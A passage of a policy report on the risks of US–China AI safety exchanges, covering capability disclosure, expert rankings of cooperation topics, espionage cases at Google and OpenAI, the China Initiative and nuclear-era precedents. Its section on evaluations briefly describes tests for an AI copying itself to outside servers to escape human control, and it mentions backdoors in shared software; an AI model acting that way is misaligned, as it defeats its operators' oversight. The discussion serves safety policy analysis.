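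The strength of the clue depends on how much more likely a laboratory with the ability is to take the precaution than one without it, which in the example is four times as likely. A published safety policy can make this ratio much larger, because outsiders can learn from it which safeguards a company will add at each level of danger. Guest and Williams point to Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which more dangerous models would require measures that outsiders might not notice, such as tighter security around the weights and controls on use inside the company. If a laboratory without the ability would take such a step only 2 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent, news of the step would raise the visitor's estimate that the laboratory has the ability from 20 to about 91 percent. A policy that helps outsiders check a company's safety promises can therefore also help them interpret its private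 precautions. In practice the clue will often be weaker, because companies may also tighten safeguards before they know whether a model needs them.

Several clues together can be stronger evidence than any one of them. After hearing about the test, the visitor might learn of a new safeguard that is also four times as likely in a laboratory with the ability as in one without it. This second clue would raise the visitor's estimate that the laboratory has the ability from 50 to 80 percent. That holds only if the clues are independent, and they often won't be, since a single cautious manager could have ordered both the test and the safeguard.

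The risks someone stresses in discussion are usually poor evidence of what the latest models can do. A biosecurity professor will talk about pathogens at every meeting regardless. The same emphasis would be stronger evidence from an engineer who had talked only about hacking the year before. Listeners can also draw the wrong conclusion, as Guest and Williams acknowledge.

People can draw the same inferences from public documents. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that new test evidence led one major AI company to raise its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Anyone who read the rating could infer that the model had become better at biology.

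### Why disclosure could matter

Guest and Williams explain how a rival could use knowledge of another country's AI systems. If it knows that the other country has excellent AI defences against hacking, it can invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in another area. If it learns that the AI in the other country's power grid fails easily, it knows what to target. It may also act more boldly once it is more certain of what its opponent can do.

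Secrecy is not always safer. Governments sometimes reveal military capabilities to reassure each other, and arms control depends on some disclosure. Guest and Williams are also unsure whether leaks would intensify a race to build more powerful AI. In one formal model they cite, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In a later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this is true only where a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of being first. Both models treat developers as coherent actors who maximise their expected gains, which real laboratories may not be.

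The effect also depends on what the rival already believed. Security agencies often assume the worst about an opponent, so an accurate leak might calm them. But many governments seem to have underestimated AI before ChatGPT, and the same leak would have alarmed them. A dialogue could even spread a false impression, because a participant may hint at an impressive secret project that nobody in the room can check. Guest and Williams therefore consider national security a much stronger reason to worry about disclosure than the possible effect on a race.

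### Four kinds of cooperation and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic comparison of subjects. They ask whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than the country that shares, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The other sensitive information is mainly about technology outside AI. For instance, scientists who estimate how much damage AI hacking could do may need to describe how their country's digital infrastructure works. A harmful partner might hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in software that the two sides build together.

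Bucknall and colleagues apply these four risks to four areas of safety work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written rules and good practices. Infrastructure includes the computers and software that safety researchers use. The table summarizes their reasons.

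| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other sensitive information | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases, because it confirms claims that someone has already made | Avoidable if both sides already know the information they are checking | Possible through details of chips or visits to data centres | A backdoor could let a rival fake compliance |
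| Protocols | Unlikely where they record established practice | Minimal where both sides have the same knowledge | Avoidable if the parties leave out security details | No direct access to AI systems, but states may push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general tools also help other research | Possible, though sharing makes a rival's progress easier to notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
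| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though a hard test may become a target | Possible through prompting methods and a measure to aim at | Depends on the subject: likelier for hacking than for bias | Low for joint test questions, higher with access to models |

They judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the two areas within each pair, and they do not want scientists to avoid the harder pair.

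Verification can involve inspectors and advanced chips, but the argument for choosing it is that inspectors can learn less by confirming a fact than by discovering one. For example, an inspector who is given a model and a dataset can check whether the developer trained the model on that data without learning anything else. Inspectors would learn a great deal if they had to find out for themselves what data the developer used. Bucknall and colleagues compare the narrower check to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with approved sensors of limited resolution.

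The comparison depends on an instrument that shows only what the parties agreed to show. Many verification methods for AI are still at an early stage, and developing one for chips could require the detailed hardware knowledge that governments want to protect. An inspector counting chips may also notice how the data centre is secured. One proposed safeguard against backdoors is to develop the tools in public and pay outsiders to find flaws.

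If scientists write protocols using only what both sides already know, neither gives much away. But this also limits how much either side learns, so the safest protocols may be the least useful. The risk rises with the level of detail. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting model weights, but only if each keeps its own security measures confidential. Similarly, Guest and Williams favour discussing how to stop AI from spreading to third countries, but warn that a detailed account of how a laboratory secures its weights could help someone steal them.

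The risks of sharing infrastructure vary more than the ranking suggests. A shared computing centre would give each side a powerful machine that it could misuse for other research. The authors see little risk to sensitive information in general software for running tests, such as Inspect, which Britain's AI safety institute developed. They also think rivals could cooperate on testing the monitoring systems around a model without the dangers of testing the model itself.

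None of the four risks quite covers capability disclosure. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a rival could become more capable or learn about other strategic technology, but they do not separately ask whether it could learn how capable the other side's AI already is. This omission probably makes protocols look safer than they are. Scientists drafting a rule on when to report an AI incident, or on which abilities should trigger extra safeguards, will want examples, and the most useful ones may come from unreleased models.

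### Which topics the experts would choose

Guest and Williams wrote their list for unofficial dialogues, so most of it concerns talk rather than joint technical work. It has seven themes:

- how developers manage risk, including lessons from outside audits and from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
- national regulation, such as whether one regulator works better than several;
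- international institutions and red lines;
- measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading to third countries;
- ways in which accidents or misuse could become catastrophic;
- technical safety methods with small capability externalities;
- evaluations, within limits.

The first five topics are low-risk mainly because participants can discuss them using only public information about their systems. Guest and Williams acknowledge that non-public information would often make the conversation more productive. A scientist who has seen an unreleased model behave strangely has much more interesting things to say about accidents than one who has only read published papers.

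RAND's commentary is more restrictive and argues that avoiding technical cooperation altogether is safer. It suggests discussing ways of managing risk, red lines, incident reporting and the experience of setting up a safety institute. It accepts that the seatbelts argument also applies to some of these subjects, but says discussing them would probably not reveal the most sensitive technical details. It adds that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a similar range in 2026, including official communication channels, non-binding safety guidelines and limited information about incidents.

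Everyone is fairly comfortable with discussing red lines and general rules, but they disagree about technical work. Guest and Williams would let scientists discuss anomaly detection in some depth, and Bucknall and colleagues include verification research in the two areas they consider easier for cooperation. RAND's advice, read strictly, would exclude both.

These are all expert judgments, and none is based on measuring what participants have learned at real meetings. The experts are also not fully independent of each other. The Bucknall paper's 22 authors include two people from RAND and one from the institute where Guest and Williams worked. Two more belong to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Bengio, another co-author, has signed statements from those dialogues. These three know the meetings well, but they also have some reason to want them to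 continue.

Guest and Williams also leave out espionage that attending a dialogue makes easier. Their list therefore doesn't protect against an intelligence collector who attends a harmless discussion of red lines to find out which engineer to invite to Nanjing.

### The dispute about evaluations

Evaluations divide the experts most, because they are useful for safety but close to capability research. Guest and Williams would allow technical discussion of tests for evasive abilities but not of tests for offensive ones. They call an ability evasive if it would help an AI system escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not run, and offensive if someone could use it as a weapon, such as knowing how to make a pathogen. Testers often use prompts or extra training to bring out the ability they are looking for, so a description of an offensive test may include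 instructions for producing a weapon. It is harder to see what a country would gain from a system that escapes its own operators.

The distinction is sensible but less clear than it looks. To copy itself to another server, a model has to plan over many steps, use computer tools and recover from mistakes. A commercial agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, needs the same skills, and so does an automated hacker. Guest and Williams acknowledge that research by METR, an American organisation that tests models, on whether AI can replicate itself might help anyone who wants to build better agents. This matters more than it did in 2024. The 2025 edition of the Singapore list describes more powerful agents as a core focus of AI developers, so many companies now have a use for this knowledge.

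Bucknall and colleagues would instead steer cooperation towards subjects that need no sensitive expertise, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, and towards general questions about whether tests are reliable. A shared method for checking that a model has not already seen the test questions would help both countries measure risk without teaching either how to build a weapon. But tests for bias do little to address the catastrophic dangers that bring many of these scientists together.

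Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants exchanges to cover more sensitive material. He considers methods of testing for dangerous new abilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share, and his examples of such abilities include discovering new pathogens and deliberately evading human control. Guest and Williams would rule out technical detail on pathogen discovery. Sheehan recognises the "fine line" between testing for an ability and building it, and would move the conversation to broader approaches if technical exchange looked too risky.

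A Carnegie Endowment article (May 2026) suggests a more practical division. Each side could explain how best to organise a red team but withhold the prompts it uses to make models disclose sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge it feeds into them in fields like biology. The article also recommends that the US government work closely with AI developers so that the talks do not accidentally reveal intellectual property.

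This line is probably the easiest to explain to a participant, because it separates how people organise a test from what they type into the model. It would stop most of the know-how transfer that RAND fears from evaluations, but it would do less to prevent disclosure. An engineer who says that the biology red team has grown from three people to thirty describes only its organisation, but still reveals something about the next model.

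Governments now face this question in practice. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed in September 2026 that the two countries set up a working group to share how each uses testing, and MacCarthy, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wanted official talks to begin with methods of assessing and reducing AI risks. Bessent has a similar plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Because companies run these tests on unreleased models, the officials and engineers in these exchanges will have to describe their methods without revealing their latest results.

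## What the agencies warn of and what the prosecutions show

Security agencies know far more about Chinese espionage than do the AI experts who rank topics for discussion. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the agencies issued three warnings that bear on scientific contact: one to American universities, one to British universities, and one to people in five allied countries with access to government information. They published few details with the last two, so court cases are a useful check. To win a conviction, prosecutors must show what a defendant took or concealed.

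### Three warnings

In August 2025, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) issued a bulletin for colleges and universities in partnership with the FBI, the National Science Foundation and several military investigation services, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *NCSC and Partners Issue New Guidance to Help U.S. Colleges and Universities* (2025). NCSC considers China the broadest and most persistent espionage threat to the United States, and lists AI first among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts.

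NCSC supports these claims with more than a dozen short, varied cases. Hackers working for an Iranian institute allegedly stole 31.5 terabytes of academic data by phishing for passwords. James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, took leave to care for a newborn child and spent almost the whole semester in China, where a state recruitment programme had promised him a professorship. He pleaded guilty to fraud that cost his university $20,189. Three other universities paid about $300,000 to $700,000 each because they had not disclosed foreign funding for researchers who also sought federal grants.

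In the case most like a joint research project, a professor shared genetic data with Chinese colleagues, and China's Ministry of Public Security later used it to profile Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority. NCSC does not accuse the professor of a crime. Scientists who share data on AI safety would have as little control over its later use as the professor did.

NCSC's example of strategic damage is weaker. Citing a MailOnline article, NCSC says that engineers refuelled a Chinese experimental reactor without shutting it down, and attributes China's progress largely to publicly available American research. If the article is right, the engineers learned from published work, which precautions at meetings could not have kept from them.

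Brading's *AFOSI, NCSC, partners alert academia to foreign threats* reports that Air Force investigators who contributed to the bulletin are concerned about international pitch competitions, especially those with links to the Chinese government. This route looks more like an exchange. A start-up founder presents an unpublished idea in the hope of investment, and a collector among the judges can learn it just by listening.

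In February 2026, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, and Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, privately briefed the leaders of more than 70 universities. They warned that Chinese agents use LinkedIn and offers of money to recruit academic staff and students, according to The Independent's *Universities and politicians briefed on China and Russia spy threat*. The UK government's *Intelligence agencies provide briefings on foreign interference* focuses more on attempts to shape or censor research and teaching.

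The best-known British case is about censorship rather than theft. Lawyers for Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University, said the university had stopped her research on forced labour in China after pressure from the Chinese authorities. The university later apologised. At its previous briefing, in 2024, MI5 raised a concern closer to the one about AI. It warned 24 vice-chancellors that states could target advanced research to strengthen their armed forces and economies, as the BBC's *Foreign states targeting UK universities, MI5 warns* reported. McCallum may have described real cases of theft to his audience in 2026, but outsiders cannot judge them.

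The third warning came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 3 June 2026, their domestic security services published the bulletin *Safeguarding our Secrets*. It concerns China's military intelligence services rather than the MSS. Their officers pose as recruiters or consultants for invented companies outside China, according to Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026).

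The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026) describes how the approach develops. The supposed company advertises for a foreign-policy or defence analyst. Applicants often have no direct access to classified material, but once it hires them, the employer presses them for "non-public" information on behalf of an unnamed client. The service warns that even a small piece of information can be useful when combined with more sensitive reports. Pay ranges from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, sometimes in cryptocurrency, according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn China Spying Threat Prompts Warning From US, Allies* (2026).

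This warning fits the policy dialogues better than the scientific ones. The main targets are officials and soldiers, but the agencies say Chinese intelligence also approaches academics, journalists and think-tank staff. Many participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue fit that description. A paid commission to write about Washington's aims in the AI talks would look like normal work to them. Still, a collector can find such people on LinkedIn without attending a dialogue.

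The five agencies say that they have identified people who did this kind of work, and that some faced prosecution while others lost their jobs or security clearances. The accounts in Insurance Journal and the Canadian release name none of these people. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "entirely fabricated".

The public parts of the three warnings do not mention AI safety dialogues. NCSC named expert networks, consulting firms and conference invitations, so the omission is some evidence that dialogues were not among its main worries. The evidence is weak because at most a few hundred people regularly attend the dialogues, and an agency with a specific concern could warn them privately.

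### Warnings about AI laboratories

Later statements focus on the companies. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Apart from the September advisory on distillation, the strongest official statements came in October, after the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. FBI Director Kash Patel called the protection of American AI "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" (US Department of Justice, 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*).

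Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said three days later that companies faced both commercial and state-sponsored espionage. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technically capable rivals, according to *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026). He cited the OpenAI arrest as an example, although the government had not said the engineer worked for any state.

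A former AI researcher has gone further and suggested that Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* notes that he gave no evidence. The suspicion is not absurd, since an employee has more access than any visitor, but his claim does not strengthen it.

### Google's files and a start-up in Shanghai

An employee committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 until spring 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material from the files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

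The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one alleged more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of over 2,000 pages. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Nobody could memorise that much engineering detail at a seminar.

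Ding was building a career in China at the same time. In 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identification card at Google so that he would seem to be in the office. Late in 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he resigned.

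In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The two crimes can involve the same files. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that only economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state. For those counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

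Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage in August but left the theft convictions in place. He found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. At most, the evidence suggested that Ding came to want to "make money off the Chinese government" between September and December 2023, months after he had finished uploading the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

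Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison, while Ding argued for home confinement (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also fined Ding $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026).

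The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

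Ding chose the files, took them and looked for investors himself. Nobody needed to invite him to a conference or draw him out over dinner. If Chhabria is right, he was not gathering the files for a state when he copied them, so he was not a non-traditional collector at that point. A theft for private profit can still strengthen a rival country, and Google would have lost the same documents either way. But this kind of theft calls for different defences, mainly controls on what employees can copy.

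### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October.

Cameras had recorded the accused OpenAI employee near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The FBI says the company then put a camera inside, which filmed him checking behind the television. Investigators also found a similar device in his bag. He faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

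OpenAI says it has seen no sign that the arrested employee improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office*. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings. Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting conversations, not foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted alone, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

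Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with governments. If the allegation is true, an engineer who already worked at a leading laboratory thought its leaders' conversation was worth the risk of prison, whatever the motive. This suggests that files and weights are not the only things worth stealing. Conversation at a safety exchange may not be as valuable, because executives speak much more freely to each other than to guests from a rival country.

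In a separate case that month, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive material. In a public letter, the three argued that the abrupt firings could make colleagues less willing to raise safety concerns. Business Standard mentions no foreign connection. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, another American company.

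### Four professors

Prosecutors have also pursued scientists over their contacts with China, and these cases seem closer to safety exchanges. The four best known involve professors in chemistry, engineering and nanotechnology. Prosecutors did not charge any of these professors with espionage or stealing a trade secret.

| Professor | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | False statements about his Chinese ties, false tax returns and unreported foreign bank accounts | A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021; the judge imposed time served (two days), six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution in April 2023 |
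| Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Wire fraud over a federal grant, a false tax return and an unreported foreign bank account | Prosecutors dropped every charge in January 2022 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Wire fraud and false statements over NASA grants | The jury could not agree in June 2021; the judge acquitted him that September |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Wire fraud and false statements over an undisclosed Chinese post | A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022; the trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in July 2024 |

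Lieber's conduct was the most serious. He had a contract with the Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese programme for recruiting foreign experts. It entitled him to as much as $50,000 a month, plus about $1.5 million for joint research, while the US Defense Department and other agencies were funding his group at Harvard. He lied to federal authorities about the arrangement. A security agency can reasonably worry about a scientist who conceals a contract that large, even without proof that any secret reached Wuhan.

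In April 2025, after completing his sentence, Lieber took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. NCSC presents this as an example of how the United States loses talent. The move complicates his case because China gained his expertise by offering him a job.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen after officials at the Department of Energy, which had funded him, told them that its rules had not required him to report the Chinese affiliations in question. FBI agents had watched Hu and his son for almost two years, according to the Knoxville News Sentinel's coverage of the trial, and an agent admitted using false information against Hu. The judge found no evidence that Hu intended to defraud NASA.

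Tao's remaining conviction concerned a form he had submitted to his university that did not mention a position at Fuzhou University. The appeals court held, by two votes to one, that prosecutors had not shown that the omission could have influenced a funding decision by the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation. The case had begun when a visiting scholar accused him of spying during a dispute over authorship.

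The four cases therefore cannot be classified by route, because prosecutors never had to show that sensitive information was passed to anyone. Undisclosed ties can still be a warning sign, since a scientist secretly paid by a foreign university may feel obliged to it and may hide what he shares. But investigators cannot tell from an omission on a form what, if anything, the scientist gave away.

### The record of the China Initiative

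All four professors were defendants under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that began in November 2018 and was supposed to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft. The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so Guo, Aloe and Hao compiled their own database for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (MIT Technology Review, 2021).

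The database includes 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of the others concerned undisclosed ties, visa fraud, hacking or smuggling. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. Of the 148 individuals charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage.

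The conviction figure looks worse than it should because some defendants were still awaiting trial and others, including alleged hackers and intelligence officers, were in China, where American police could not arrest them. The initiative also had successes, such as the conviction of Xu Yanjun. But the cases against professors, which were the most directly about scientific contact, did badly once judges and funding agencies examined them closely.

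Matthew Olsen, who then led the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said his review had found no decisions based on racial prejudice, but accepted that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department kept prosecuting thefts that benefit China, and indicted Ding two years later.

### The effect on scientists

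Researchers have tried to measure how the investigations affected people who did nothing wrong. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. Most respondents still wanted to contribute to American science.

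Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the pandemic, which brought a rise in anti-Asian violence, could explain some of the fear. A 2021 survey by the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, and the University of Arizona also asked scientists of other backgrounds. Among its 1,949 respondents, about 51 percent of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to the general mood on campus.

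Xie's group also tracked scientists' actual moves, using the addresses on their papers. Nearly 20,000 scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021, and departures accelerated after 2018. Better salaries and laboratories in China, along with pandemic travel problems, probably account for part of the increase, but the data cannot separate these causes cleanly.

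Scientists also lost jobs without going to court. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, asked universities about foreign ties that its grant holders might have hidden. *Pall of suspicion* (Jeffrey Mervis, 2023), published in the journal Science, reported that 103 of the 246 scientists had lost their positions. About 81 percent of those under scrutiny identified as Asian. Some had broken disclosure rules, but very few faced criminal charges.

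Researchers who grew up in China and work in the West often know both scientific communities, which makes them natural organisers and interpreters for safety exchanges. Their connections to China also make them likely targets for Chinese intelligence. If they fear that reporting a suspicious invitation will make them suspects, some will keep quiet, and the security agencies will lose reports they ask for.

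### Why so few cases involve exchanges

There seems to be no public prosecution over information passed at an AI safety exchange. One explanation is that exchanges are a minor route for taking secrets. Ding had a Google laptop and more than a year to copy documents, and a visiting scientist has neither. Investigators also spent over three years closely examining the grants, contracts, travel and bank accounts of academics with ties to China, and in the best-known cases they mostly found undeclared jobs and income. If Chinese intelligence had been taking large quantities of secret research through ordinary collaboration, those investigations should have uncovered some of it.

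The other explanation is that elicitation is rarely a crime. American law forbids obtaining a trade secret by deception, but prosecutors would have to identify the secret, show that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and prove what the visitor knew and intended. They would find it very hard to persuade a jury that a careless remark about the next model passing nearly every hacking test was a stolen trade secret. Ding's prosecutors had thousands of pages and an application to a government programme, and Chhabria still found that they had not proved Ding intended to help the Chinese state.

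A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of detection. Suppose collectors had obtained something useful at exchanges on *n* separate occasions, and each occasion had a probability *p* of leading to a public case. The probability of seeing no cases at all is:

(1 − p)^n

To illustrate with invented numbers, if there had been 50 such occasions and each had a 20 percent chance of coming to light, the probability of no cases would be about one in 70,000. With a 1 percent chance each, it would be about 60 percent. Theft of documents leaves log entries and copies, so its chance of coming to light is closer to 20 percent. For elicitation over coffee, the chance is probably closer to 1 percent, or lower.

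The court record is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has regularly used exchanges to steal code, chip designs or large sets of files, but it provides almost no evidence about elicitation or capability disclosure. Even the OpenAI case was discovered because of a physical device behind a television.

Both explanations are probably true. Exchanges probably contribute little to the thefts that reach court, and an unknown amount to what intelligence collectors learn by talking. More prosecutions would not settle the question. Reports of suspicious approaches would be more useful, particularly if agencies recorded how the recruiter first met the target. Britain is giving university leaders a secure portal for reporting such approaches directly to the security services, as part of a £3 million package that accompanied the MI5 briefing. If many of the reported approaches began with a contact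 made at a safety meeting, the agencies would have better evidence of the danger than court cases have yet provided.

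## What nuclear safety exchanges with the Soviet Union and China showed

American nuclear scientists met Soviet and Chinese colleagues long before the first AI safety dialogues. Congress, the intelligence agencies and the FBI later investigated some of those contacts far more closely than anyone has publicly investigated an AI safety meeting, so both sides of the AI debate cite the nuclear record. Supporters of exchange point to a nuclear weapons lock that Washington explained to Moscow, and critics can point to a 1999 congressional report that accused China of stealing warhead designs.

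### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop a thief, a terrorist or an officer acting without orders. It does not make the weapon more powerful or more accurate.

In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of these locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Washington had good reason to want Soviet weapons under firm control. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about the weapons. American experts could describe a device that requires a code without revealing the codes or the warhead's design. Later locks were harder to explain safely. Engineers built them deeper into the weapon to stop anyone from bypassing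 them, so a full explanation of one would also describe part of the weapon.

China asked for the same help and did not get it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the request reached Washington. Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he recounts. In the early 1980s, Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He went as a private citizen. His hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, most of which he said he did not answer, and asked for help with the locks. Agnew passed on the request, but officials at the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

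Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted, and the legal argument for it looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, as a country that has them. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have got help with the locks from Russia.

The treaty is a more serious obstacle for Pakistan, which it does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. RAND also gives a strategic reason for withholding the locks. A government that doubts its control over its weapons may keep them disassembled or far from their missiles. American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons ready to fire, which could add more danger than the locks removed.

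RAND also thinks that earlier personal contact between American and Soviet experts helped them cooperate, and that a lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. That is plausible but hard to test on three countries that differed in so many other ways. Contact alone was not enough. By 1994 American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years and the Chinese again wanted to discuss weapon safety, but the State Department still kept the subject out of the programme it approved.

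### The Corson report

The disclosure about the locks was deliberate, but in the early 1980s American officials worried more about accidental disclosures. Some wanted to restrict what universities published and which Soviet scientists they hosted. The US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, is usually called the Corson report.

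The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology. It had done so by many routes, including espionage, legal purchases of equipment and illegal resale through other countries. The panel concluded that open scientific communication had played a very small part.

The panel's evidence came largely from intelligence agency briefings, some of them classified. Outsiders could not check the individual cases, and university scientists had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the panel also included former defence officials, and the agencies had every reason to show it their most worrying examples. The finding is about relative size, and a channel that carries a very small share of what a country acquires can still carry something important. The panel did not claim that scientific visits were free of intelligence collection.

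### How the weapons laboratories came to work together

Chinese scientists began visiting American nuclear laboratories in the 1970s, mostly to see accelerators and other equipment for basic physics. Los Alamos received a 12-member delegation in July 1978. The laboratory kept visitors away from sensitive facilities and classified information, which was practical because its basic research had its own buildings outside the secret areas.

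The laboratory knew much less about who its guests were. One member of the 1978 delegation was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Fudan University whose ties to the weapons programme were not well known even in China. At a Washington banquet in January 1979, a physicist who introduced himself as K. C. Wang asked Agnew about his interests, and Agnew replied, "Defense science." Agnew did not know that the man was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. The dinner led to an invitation from Yang to visit China, and over the next decade Yang brought the two weapons establishments together.

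The episode shows that even a scientist who runs a weapons laboratory and has access to American intelligence may know little about a pleasant dinner companion. But nothing in Hecker's account suggests that Agnew gave away a secret.

Hecker visited China twice in 1994. The Soviet Union had collapsed a little over two years earlier, and Americans were helping Russian laboratories guard their plutonium and highly enriched uranium. He wanted to know whether China's material was at risk too. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre near Beijing, he found security practices "lax or non-existent". He proposed cooperation on basic science, converting military research to civilian use, securing nuclear material and the safety of the weapons themselves.

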